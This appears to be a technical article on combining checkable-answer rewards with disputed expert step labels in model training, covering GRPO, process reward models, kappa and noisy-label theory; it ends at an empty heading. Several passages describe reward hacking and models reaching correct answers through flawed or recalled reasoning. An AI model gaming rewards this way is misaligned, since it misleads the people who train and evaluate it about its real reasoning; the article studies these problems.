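# Weighting Checkable Answers Against Disputed Step Labels in Training

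## Two training signals: checked answers and judged steps

People who train machine-learning models can give feedback on a model's final answer and on the intermediate steps or observations that lead to it. In many fields, the answer can be checked reliably, but only experts can judge the steps, and they often disagree. Developers must then decide how much weight to give the disputed judgements relative to the checked answers. This problem arises in medical image analysis, in mathematical and programming tasks, and in conversational systems that question patients.

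A dermatologist examines a mole through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin, and notes features such as irregular globules, which are clumps of pigment that vary in size and spacing. If the mole looks suspicious, a surgeon removes tissue and a pathologist decides whether it is melanoma. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) collected images of 200 lesions that all had a tissue diagnosis, 99 of them melanomas, and had five dermatologists record the features independently. Their agreement on irregular globules had a kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was highest for shiny white streaks, at 0.55, and was 0.05 for structureless brown areas. Each lesion therefore has one settled diagnosis, but the description of its features depends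 a good deal on which dermatologist recorded them.

The same situation occurs in mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a school problem about two people catching sea animals at the beach. The model calculates the second person's catch of each animal in three steps, adds everything up in a fourth, and leaves a blank line before giving the correct answer, 32. An annotator marked the blank line as the first mistake, so the solution counted as incorrectly reasoned, although Uesato and colleagues would have accepted it.

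An outcome label records whether the final answer was right, based on a check that does not depend on judging the steps, such as a tissue diagnosis, a reference number or a suite of software tests. A step label records a judgement about whether an intermediate step is correct or an observed feature is present. Uesato and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback for language models, using grade-school problems. They found that both led to similar rates of wrong answers, but feedback on steps gave sounder reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more human labels, and in that study step labels also produced a better model for judging final answers.

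### Learning from checkable answers

Training on checkable answers is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples a complete solution to a problem, called a rollout. A program compares the final answer with a stored one, or runs the generated code against tests, and returns a number, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This number is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. Training then makes high-scoring rollouts more probable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has to read the individual rollouts, although somebody still has to supply an answer or a test for every new task.

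A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect on a problem. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average over a group of rollouts for the same problem. Each rollout gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

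A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. The update then strengthens or weakens every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt in proportion to that attempt's advantage.

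This arithmetic has two weaknesses. Every token in a rollout shares one advantage, so a decisive step and a pointless detour in the same correct solution get equal credit. And if all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a 5% chance of success per attempt and eight attempts, this happens about two times in three. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how common all-zero groups are in *VeriGate*. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO training. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the shares were 82.9% and 78.2%. These are small models. A stronger one would solve more of the same problems, but it would still produce all-zero groups on problems it almost never solves.

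Step labels can fill both gaps, but training requires scores for millions of new steps, more than human annotators can provide. Developers therefore train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step of a solution. For the PRM that Uesato and colleagues built, annotators marked the first major mistake in a solution. All steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a form of GRPO that uses step scores. It standardises all step scores in the group, then gives each token the sum of the standardised scores for steps that end at or after it. A token early in a solution therefore receives credit for good steps that follow.

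### The combined objective

Most ways of using both signals are versions of one sum:

L = L_answer + λ Σ_j w_j L_step,j

L is the loss, which training minimizes. L_answer measures the error on the final answer, and L_step,j measures how far the model's j-th step, or its prediction for the j-th feature, is from the expert's label. The step weight λ sets how much all the step labels together count relative to the answer, and the individual weights w_j divide that influence among the steps. A trainer using the dermatologists' data might give shiny white streaks a large w_j and structureless brown areas a weight near zero.

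Doubling every w_j and halving λ leaves the sum unchanged, so it is sensible to fix the average w_j at 1 and use λ to set the overall strength. The number of steps also matters. Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues report agreement on 22 feature ratings. If a model were trained on all of them with λ and every w_j set to 1, the sum would contain 22 feature terms and one diagnosis term, so it would heavily favour the features even though λ looks neutral.

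In supervised learning, the sum serves directly as the loss. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gave it a standard form, with every w_j equal to 1, for models that first predict human-named features and then predict the answer from those features alone. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary training on the answer, and the model's internal "features" need not match the human-named ones. As λ grows without limit, the method approaches a two-stage procedure in which the model first learns the features without regard to the answer, then learns to predict the answer from them. Recent work such as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still uses the same weighted sum.

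Reinforcement learning uses the sum as a reward, replacing losses with scores that training tries to increase. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a language model on simulated patients. The model asks for one finding at a time, loses 0.03 points per question, and then commits to an action whose value depends on the patient's hidden condition. An action worth 0.90 after three questions earns 0.81. During training, each question also earns a credit equal to how much its answer reduces uncertainty (measured as entropy) about the hidden condition. Murphy and Saenz multiply this credit by λ and add it to the reward.

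The simulator's probabilities determine that credit exactly, without expert opinion, yet the choice of λ still mattered. Resolving the disputes about step labels would therefore not settle which λ to use. In a task about adjusting a drug dose, the model asked too few questions when λ was too small and too many when it was too large. Each dosing result comes from a single training run, so the specific λ values are not very reliable. But the risk of setting λ too high follows from the formula, because once λ times the credit exceeds 0.03, asking a question increases the total reward even if its answer could not change the decision.

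In GRPO, if all rollouts in a group have the same outcome, subtracting the group mean removes the outcome reward, and only the step rewards distinguish the rollouts. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) presents this as a benefit, and it is one when the step rewards are good. But suppose four rollouts all fail, their step scores add up to 3, 1, 1 and 1, and λ is 0.1. The combined rewards are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if only the first had found the right answer. A λ of 0.001 gives the same advantages because λ cancels, so choosing a small λ does not reduce the influence of disputed labels in these groups.

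Standardising the rewards before weighting and adding them can prevent this. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on models that operate graphical interfaces, standardises the outcome and step rewards separately, multiplies the standardised step rewards by a coefficient, and then adds the two. The coefficient therefore still scales the update in a tied group.

### Three reasons to use step labels

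Trainers want step labels for different reasons, and the same amount of disagreement does more damage under some than under others.

One reason to label steps is to locate the one that caused success or failure. Lightman and colleagues observe that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning where a solution failed is much more informative than learning that it failed. People are fairly good at finding the first mistake. In the study by Uesato and colleagues, annotators agreed on it 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915, on solutions that came mostly from problems the model tended to get wrong. This slightly overstates agreement, because the researchers had used the same problems to identify and remove unreliable annotators. If one annotator puts the first mistake at step 3 and another at step 6, their labels conflict only on steps 3, 4 and 5. Checking the final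 answer also limits the harm from mislabelled steps. They send some credit to the wrong place, but as long as the group contains both right and wrong answers, the outcome reward still pushes the model towards the right ones.

Step labels can also catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, one model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but justified this by saying that "there are 2 days in a day". Newer and stronger models also reach right answers through faulty reasoning. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students with competition experience read solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcome rewards. Of the solutions to 146 competition-type problems with a definite answer, 80.1% had a correct answer and 39.7% had sound reasoning. According to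 *FAPO* (2025), such flawed solutions persist throughout training on answer rewards. They speed up learning early, while the model cannot yet produce fully correct solutions, and may hold it back later.

Disagreement is much more harmful when step labels are used to tell sound solutions from lucky ones. Both kinds of solution have the same outcome label, so the whole difference in reward comes from the disputed judgement. That judgement is also harder to make. When Uesato and colleagues asked whether the full reasoning was correct in solutions with correct answers, two raters agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, partly because kappa tends to be low when nearly all labels are the same. Uesato and colleagues explain the lower agreement by noting that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear mistake, while a flaw in one with a correct answer tends to be subtle. Lightman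 and colleagues let annotators label doubtful steps "neutral" instead of positive or negative, which postpones the decision about how to reward an ambiguous step.

Finally, step labels can enforce requirements that the answer check does not cover. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists a case where a model suggested SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, without asking about drug allergies. This omission would not harm most patients, so a check on the final recommendation would usually pass it. If asking questions is penalised, as in the simulations by Murphy and Saenz, the outcome reward favours leaving the question out. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set for medical PRMs, counts such omissions as step errors. In one example, the reasoning goes ahead without a current kidney-function result or a question about earlier reactions to contrast agents.

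A weighted sum is a poor way to enforce requirements like these, because good scores elsewhere can make up for a skipped safety question. In *Doctor-R1*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored each turn of a simulated consultation on eight qualities, including safety, information gathering and empathy, and gave a separate reward for the final diagnosis. They normally combined the eight scores in a weighted sum, but if the safety score fell below a threshold, the turn received −1 regardless of the other seven.

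Experts disagree about requirements differently from how they disagree about errors. Two doctors reading a transcript will rarely disagree about whether the allergy question appears in it, but they may well disagree about whether this patient, with this drug, needed to be asked. The second disagreement is about standards, and ten more opinions would only measure it more precisely. Someone responsible for the system has to set the rule, after which labeling becomes nearly mechanical. Accuracy on final answers cannot guide the choice of λ here either, because a question that almost never changes the recommendation will look like wasted effort on any test that scores only the recommendation.

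## What training on answers alone achieves and what it misses

Setting λ to zero keeps disputed step labels out of training and costs the least. A sound check of the answer is also hard to game. Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics and programming came from rewards based on such checks.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known demonstration of training on answers alone. DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question. The reward gave equal weight to a right answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions and did not score the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's solutions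 also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although the reward did not depend on either.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and gives three reasons for abandoning them. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because models may label steps poorly and people cannot label enough of them. Finally, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without reasoning any better, and retraining the scorer to prevent this takes a lot of resources.

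Only the difficulty of judging steps involves expert disagreement. Reward hacking would remain even if every expert agreed on every label, because the PRM would still be an imperfect copy of their judgement. DeepSeek also avoided learned scorers of final answers on reasoning tasks because of reward hacking. It did use a learned scorer for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* says that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions, and it presents the failed attempts to train with them as experience rather than as proof that the approach cannot work.

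Training on answers had its own problems. DeepSeek first tried smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and they did not improve meaningfully on AIME. The large model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed the mixing in a later version by rewarding the share of words in the target language, though this slightly reduced performance. This reward applies to the reasoning process, but a program can compute it without an expert.

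### What the theory promises

One number per solution seems to carry little information about which steps helped. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions this costs less than one would expect. They consider a fixed set of recorded solutions, each with only a total reward. The learner fits a function that scores individual steps, choosing it so that the scores in each solution add up as closely as possible to the recorded total. It then uses these fitted scores as if someone had labelled the steps. For any policy (a way of choosing steps), the error in its estimated average reward is at most, up to a constant factor,

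H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded solutions, |R| is the number of candidate scoring functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often the policy takes a step in a state to how often the recorded data contain that step in that state. If solutions become twice as long and C stays the same, the learner needs eight times as much data for the same guarantee, so the data requirement grows substantially with length, but not exponentially.

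The result is surprising because errors in the fitted scores could cancel. The function might overrate step 2 and underrate step 5 by the same amount and still match every total. The proof limits this cancellation by using paths that pass through the same state. If the errors before that state varied from path to path, no single error afterwards could cancel them all, and the totals would fit badly.

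The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The total reward is the sum of the step rewards.
- The true scoring function is among the candidates.
- The current state contains everything about the past that matters for what follows (the Markov property).
- The recorded data cover the steps that the new policy will take.

Coverage is the weak point for language models. If each token is a step, the state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of entire solutions. Suppose the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten particular choices. C can stay at 2 if many routes lead to the same states, but if every state is the full text, C is 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, and the bound requires 512 times as much data.

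The assumption about sums matters for a different reason, which is that the theorem is about earning the total reward. If that reward is 1 for a right answer, a solution that reaches the answer by luck earns the full reward. More outcome data will then produce more right answers, but the theorem gives no reason to expect sounder reasoning.

In GRPO the model gathers new data as it trains, and the theory for that setting is more mixed. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals under similar conditions. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from totals takes a number of attempts exponential in d, the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes roughly d². Those step rewards may be noisy, but they must be right on average. Expert labels can meet that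 condition when experts disagree at random, because of slips and unclear cases, but generally not when they disagree systematically because they apply different thresholds. The proven advantage of step rewards therefore does not extend to labels with a consistent bias.

Developers can also use answer checks to score individual steps without experts. They complete a solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, then compare how often each set of completions reaches the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding this difference, called the step's advantage, leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Rewarding the success rate after the step alone can lead to a worse policy. Both scores depend entirely on the answer check, so a bad step that tends to lead to a right answer will score well.

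### Right answers with flawed reasoning

The usual evidence that training on answers alone is not enough comes from 2022 experiments by Uesato and colleagues on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without learned scorers, a model trained on final answers got 23.5% of problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. The difference in reasoning looked much larger. Among solutions with right answers, 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

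Those two models also had different starting points, which account for much of the gap. Some models started from a prompt with five worked examples, and others from training on thousands of human-written solutions. In all the results below, the system wrote 96 solutions per problem and a learned scorer helped pick one. A scorer trained on answers learns to predict after each step whether the solution will end in the right answer.

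| Starting point | Signal in reinforcement learning | Scorer that picks the solution | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in a prompt | Final answers | Answer-trained | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five examples in a prompt | Answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Final answers | Answer-trained | 14.2% | 3.7% |
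| Human-written solutions | Answer-trained scorer | Answer-trained | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step-trained scorer (PRM) | Step-trained | 12.9% | 3.8% |

For models first trained on human-written solutions, further training on final answers produced reasoning as sound as training against a PRM did. The two raters disagreed too often for differences of a few tenths of a percentage point to be meaningful. Without human-written solutions, replacing the raw answer reward with a scorer trained on answers still cut flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. That scorer's outputs agreed better with human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset. A likely explanation is that a wrong step in a short arithmetic problem rarely leads to the right number, so answer labels and step labels nearly coincide on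 such problems.

On harder problems, solutions with right answers are more likely to contain errors in their steps. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first error in solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two collections of olympiad-level problems. The share rose with difficulty for every model. It partly reflects a strict standard, since a missing justification could count as an error. Zheng and colleagues also discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which too few annotators agreed.

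Those models are now old, and the size of the problem varied considerably among the stronger models of 2025. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked models for full proofs on problems that normally require only a final answer. Former olympiad contestants and finalists in national selection graded the proofs. When a valid proof was required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its final-answer accuracy, while o3 lost almost 30%.

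The best recent measurement concerns physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. In eight of these, the model made the error while exploring an approach or repaired it before concluding. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that did not change the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. One was about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "lowers", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

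The number of lucky solutions is small and uncertain, and the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases. Other work suggests the same thing, though. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which earlier statements a model uses to derive its answer and finds that most erroneous steps are not among them. In a manual check of such errors, the model had switched to another strategy in 40% of cases and had corrected the mistake in 33%.

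This weakens the case against answer-only training for strong models, and it also shows a risk in training on step labels. Yeadon and colleagues counted a false claim as an error even if the model later withdrew it. That rule is reasonable for measuring errors, but as a training reward it would penalise a model that tries an idea, finds the mistake and recovers, and it could favour one that writes down less of its exploration.

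### How much reward is undeserved

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the problem with two probabilities. Let α be the chance that the model reasons validly, and ε the chance that flawed reasoning still lands on the right answer. Assume that valid reasoning always gives the right answer. The model then earns a reward of 1 with probability α through valid reasoning, and with probability (1 − α)ε through luck. The expected reward is

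α + (1 − α)ε = (1 − ε)α + ε

With α = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.76, of which 0.06 comes from right answers reached through flawed reasoning. These make up about 8% of all right answers, and GRPO reinforces them as strongly as those reached through valid reasoning.

While ε stays fixed, this is fairly harmless. Every increase of 0.1 in α still raises the reward by 0.08, so the model can increase its reward only by reasoning validly more often. The danger is that training can also raise ε. If ε goes from 0.2 to 0.4 while α stays at 0.7, the reward rises to 0.82. Raising α to 0.775 instead would have given the same reward, so the outcome reward alone does not show which of the two happened.

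ε can rise when the model recalls answers it saw before training on rewards began. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone. Some of its solutions jumped from invalid steps to the correct result. The researchers made the model answer the same problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the problems with such jumps, compared with 63% of the problems where the reasoning was flawed in other ways. This suggests that the model often had access to the answer without deriving it, but does not prove memorisation. Larger models also reached right answers through flawed reasoning, though less often. On 32 questions that the small model had got right only through flawed reasoning, GPT-5 reasoned badly in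 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The researchers chose these questions to provoke the problem, so the rates are higher than would be expected in ordinary use.

Estimates of ε depend heavily on what counts as flawed. Yeadon and colleagues counted 130 solutions with no error, 83 with a wrong answer and 24 with a right answer but a false step. If any false step makes the reasoning flawed, α is 0.55 and ε is 24/107, or 0.22. If a solution with a right answer is flawed only when it lacks a valid argument, as two of the 24 do, α is 0.64 and ε is about 0.02. The shares Guo and colleagues found on competition problems give a much higher ε, about 0.67, assuming all the sound solutions had right answers.

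Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses in a sample of 2,000 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they use step scores to filter such responses out of training. Another model, Claude, judged the reasoning, so the figure reflects any errors Claude made, and some of the flaws may again be harmless slips.

The answer format also affects how often a blind guess is right. The chance is one in a thousand on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and one in four on a question with four options. *ReasoningFlow* reports that for several models, erroneous steps went unused far more often on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, than on AIME, and attributes this to the limited choice of answers.

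A diagnosis of "melanoma" or "not melanoma" is an extreme case. In a set like the dermoscopy collection described earlier, where about half the lesions are melanomas, a model that misreads every feature would still be right about half the time by guessing. With α = 0.7 and ε = 0.5, the reward is 0.85, of which 0.15 is undeserved. Outcome labels are therefore least informative about the quality of the steps in the kind of task where experts also disagree most about those steps.

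### When the answer check is wrong

Outcome labels contain mistakes too. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Mistakes were more common in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 randomly chosen BIRD examples and had to correct 372 (62%). Five models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

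Earlier studies suggested that wrong answers hardly harm reinforcement learning. In one, a model trained on labels that were supposedly all incorrect came within 5% of one trained on correct labels. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those "incorrect" labels were in fact correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker did not recognise an equivalent form. They removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. Accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8% with 100%. Training on entirely wrong labels was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. Five modifications of the training algorithm, some of them designed to correct for noise, did not help noticeably when half the labels were wrong.

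In this experiment, a small share of wrong answers does little damage, while a large share does a lot. The pattern of the mistakes also matters. If a checker reversed its verdict at random on 10% of rollouts, right answers would still earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so training would push in the correct direction, only less efficiently. A wrong stored answer, by contrast, penalises the right solution every time the problem comes up. The wrong labels in the mathematics experiment were mistakes that the model itself tended to make, so it could earn reward by repeating them. Its average reward was 149% higher on these labels than on correct ones.

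A wrong answer can also corrupt the step labels if the judge has seen it. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven language models solutions with wrong answers and told them those answers were known to be correct. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly when judging without seeing any answer. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the models found no errors in 98 of those cases, compared with 2 when given the true answer. The experiment did not include human judges, but human annotators often work with a reference solution too, including those who labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues and for Zheng and colleagues. Agreement between step labels and outcome labels is therefore weaker evidence that either is correct when the annotators knew the answer.

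In medicine, the outcome label is often itself an expert's judgement. Pathologists can disagree about a biopsy, especially when the lesion lies between an unusual mole and an early melanoma. A second reading catches careless mistakes, but two pathologists may also use different thresholds for melanoma. In that case, a model trained on one pathologist's diagnoses will learn that pathologist's threshold, and a test set labelled by the same person will not show it as an error.

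## What kappa measures and what it implies about label error

Someone deciding how far to trust step labels needs to know how often a label is wrong and whether more labels would help. Under fairly strict assumptions, one can calculate the error rate from kappa. Whether more labels would help depends on why the raters disagree, which kappa does not show because it counts careless slips and differences in threshold alike as disagreement.

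### Calculating agreement

Suppose two dermatologists, A and B, look at the same 100 lesions and record whether each has irregular globules:

| | B: present | B: absent | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A: absent | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total for B | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 70 lesions, so the observed agreement P_o is 0.70. Some of this would occur even if neither looked at the images. If A said "present" at random half the time and B 40% of the time, both would say "present" for 20% of lesions and "absent" for 30%. The chance agreement P_e is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

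κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters and uses each rater's own label frequencies to calculate chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters and uses their pooled label frequencies instead. Its observed agreement for each item is the share of rater pairs that agree, so a two-to-one vote counts as one third. The dermatologists' pooled rate of "present" is 45%, which gives a chance agreement of 0.505, and their Fleiss' kappa is 0.39.

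Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0.40 here, compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement. It also works with missing ratings, ordered categories and measurements. When no ratings are missing, it is usually close to Fleiss' kappa. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with unstated premises, for example, the two differ only in the third decimal place.

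Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With two categories, that term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the pooled share of "present" labels. It never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks towards zero when nearly all labels are the same, while kappa's chance term grows towards 1. For the dermatologists, AC1 is 0.41. All four statistics are within about 0.01 of each other on this table, so the choice between kappa and AC1 matters mainly when one label dominates.

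Raters often record many features for one case. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes measuring their agreement either on each feature separately, as a yes-or-no question, or on the whole set as one answer, using the distance between sets. A trainer who wants to set the individual weights w_j needs the figure for each feature, because a single number for the whole set does not show which features the raters dispute.

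### What "moderate" agreement means

Researchers often translate kappa into words using a scale by Landis and Koch. Kappas of zero or less count as "poor". The scale divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, which it calls "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect", so a kappa of 0.5 is "moderate". A value on a boundary belongs to the lower band. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, with values above 0.6 generally acceptable and values above 0.8 strong. Neither scale is based on the performance of models trained on the labels.

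Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, point out that an agreement figure has no direct connection to clinical usefulness. They also warn against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* illustrates the problem with one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, whose kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and whose AC1 on the same patients was 0.757 (which would be "substantial").

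### From agreement to accuracy

Accuracy is a more useful quantity for training than a verbal grade. Suppose that a feature is truly present in half the cases, that each rater is right with probability q whether it is present or absent, and that the raters' mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so P_o = q² + (1 − q)². Each says "present" half the time, so P_e = 1/2. Substituting these gives

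κ = 2[q² + (1 − q)²] − 1 = (2q − 1)²

and therefore

q = (1 + √κ) / 2

The square root makes low kappas look better than one might expect, because kappa reflects the mistakes of two people and a single label contains only one person's.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | slight | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | slight | 0.72 | 0.81 |
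| 0.40 | fair | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.69 | substantial | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.80 | substantial | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A majority of three raters is right when at least two of them are right, which has probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). At a kappa of 0.20, taking the majority raises accuracy from 72% to 81%. At 0.05, the value for structureless brown areas in the dermoscopy study, the majority would still be wrong about a third of the time.

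Bakeman (2022), who wrote a program that estimates accuracy from a table of ratings, suggests 85% or 90% as a reasonable goal for observers. With balanced yes-or-no labels, these correspond to kappas of 0.49 and 0.64. The number of categories also matters. With k equally common categories and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the formula becomes

κ = ((kq − 1) / (k − 1))²

A kappa of 0.40 then implies 82% accuracy with two categories but only 71% with five, so directly comparing the kappa of a correct-or-incorrect label with that of a five-point score is misleading.

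### How many clean labels a noisy one is worth

A model can still learn from labels that are often wrong, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, analysed this for a learner that has a list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Each label is independently wrong with probability η, which is 1 − q in the notation used here. The correct rule disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong, at a rate of η. A rule that is wrong in a share ε of cases disagrees at a rate of

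ε(1 − η) + (1 − ε)η = η + ε(1 − 2η)

With labels that are 75% accurate, the correct rule disagrees with 25% of them and a rule that is wrong in 10% of cases disagrees with 30%. The gap is 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for clean labels. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many. In general, label accuracy q multiplies the gap by 2q − 1 and the number of examples needed by 1/(2q − 1)², which is 1/κ under the assumptions above. So n labels are about as informative as κn clean ones.

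Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, reached a similar result by correcting the loss. When mistakes in both directions are equally likely, they replace the loss ℓ for an observed label y with

ℓ̃(y) = [q ℓ(y) − (1 − q) ℓ(−y)] / (2q − 1)

where −y is the opposite label. Take a loss of 0 for a prediction that matches the label and 1 for one that does not, and let q be 0.75. The corrected loss is −0.5 for a match and 1.5 for a mismatch. A correct prediction matches the label 75% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0, as it would be with clean labels. For a wrong prediction, the average is 1. The correction thus removes the error on average, but individual values now lie 2 apart instead of 1.

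When someone compares two similar models on the same cases, this wider spread multiplies the variance by about 4, which again is 1/κ. Measuring the error rate of one good model is harder. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, clean labels would vary little, so noise at this level increases the variance about ninefold.

With enough data, such methods can work even with very poor labels. Natarajan and colleagues reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset after flipping 40% of the labels. Two raters with that error rate would have a kappa of 0.04, so by the rule above each clean label would be worth 25 of theirs.

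Better algorithms cannot remove most of this loss. *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) compares the information a learner needs to identify the right rule with the most that each noisy label can supply. For a balanced yes-or-no question, a clean label supplies 1 bit, while a label with 72% accuracy supplies at most 0.15 bits, slightly less than the 0.20 that kappa suggests. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) proves a more favourable general limit, which would allow n noisy labels to be worth (2q − 1)n clean ones, or 45 per 100 at this accuracy. That limit covers many kinds of corruption, but the calculations above are sharper for simple random flips.

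The rule also helps decide how to spend a labelling budget. At a kappa of 0.20, a majority vote of three ratings has an accuracy of 81%, which makes it worth 0.39 of a clean label. Three single ratings of different steps cost the same and are together worth 0.60. If unlabelled steps are plentiful and the mistakes are random, labelling more steps once is better than labelling the same steps three times. Some steps still need several ratings so that we can measure agreement.

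### Where the assumptions fail

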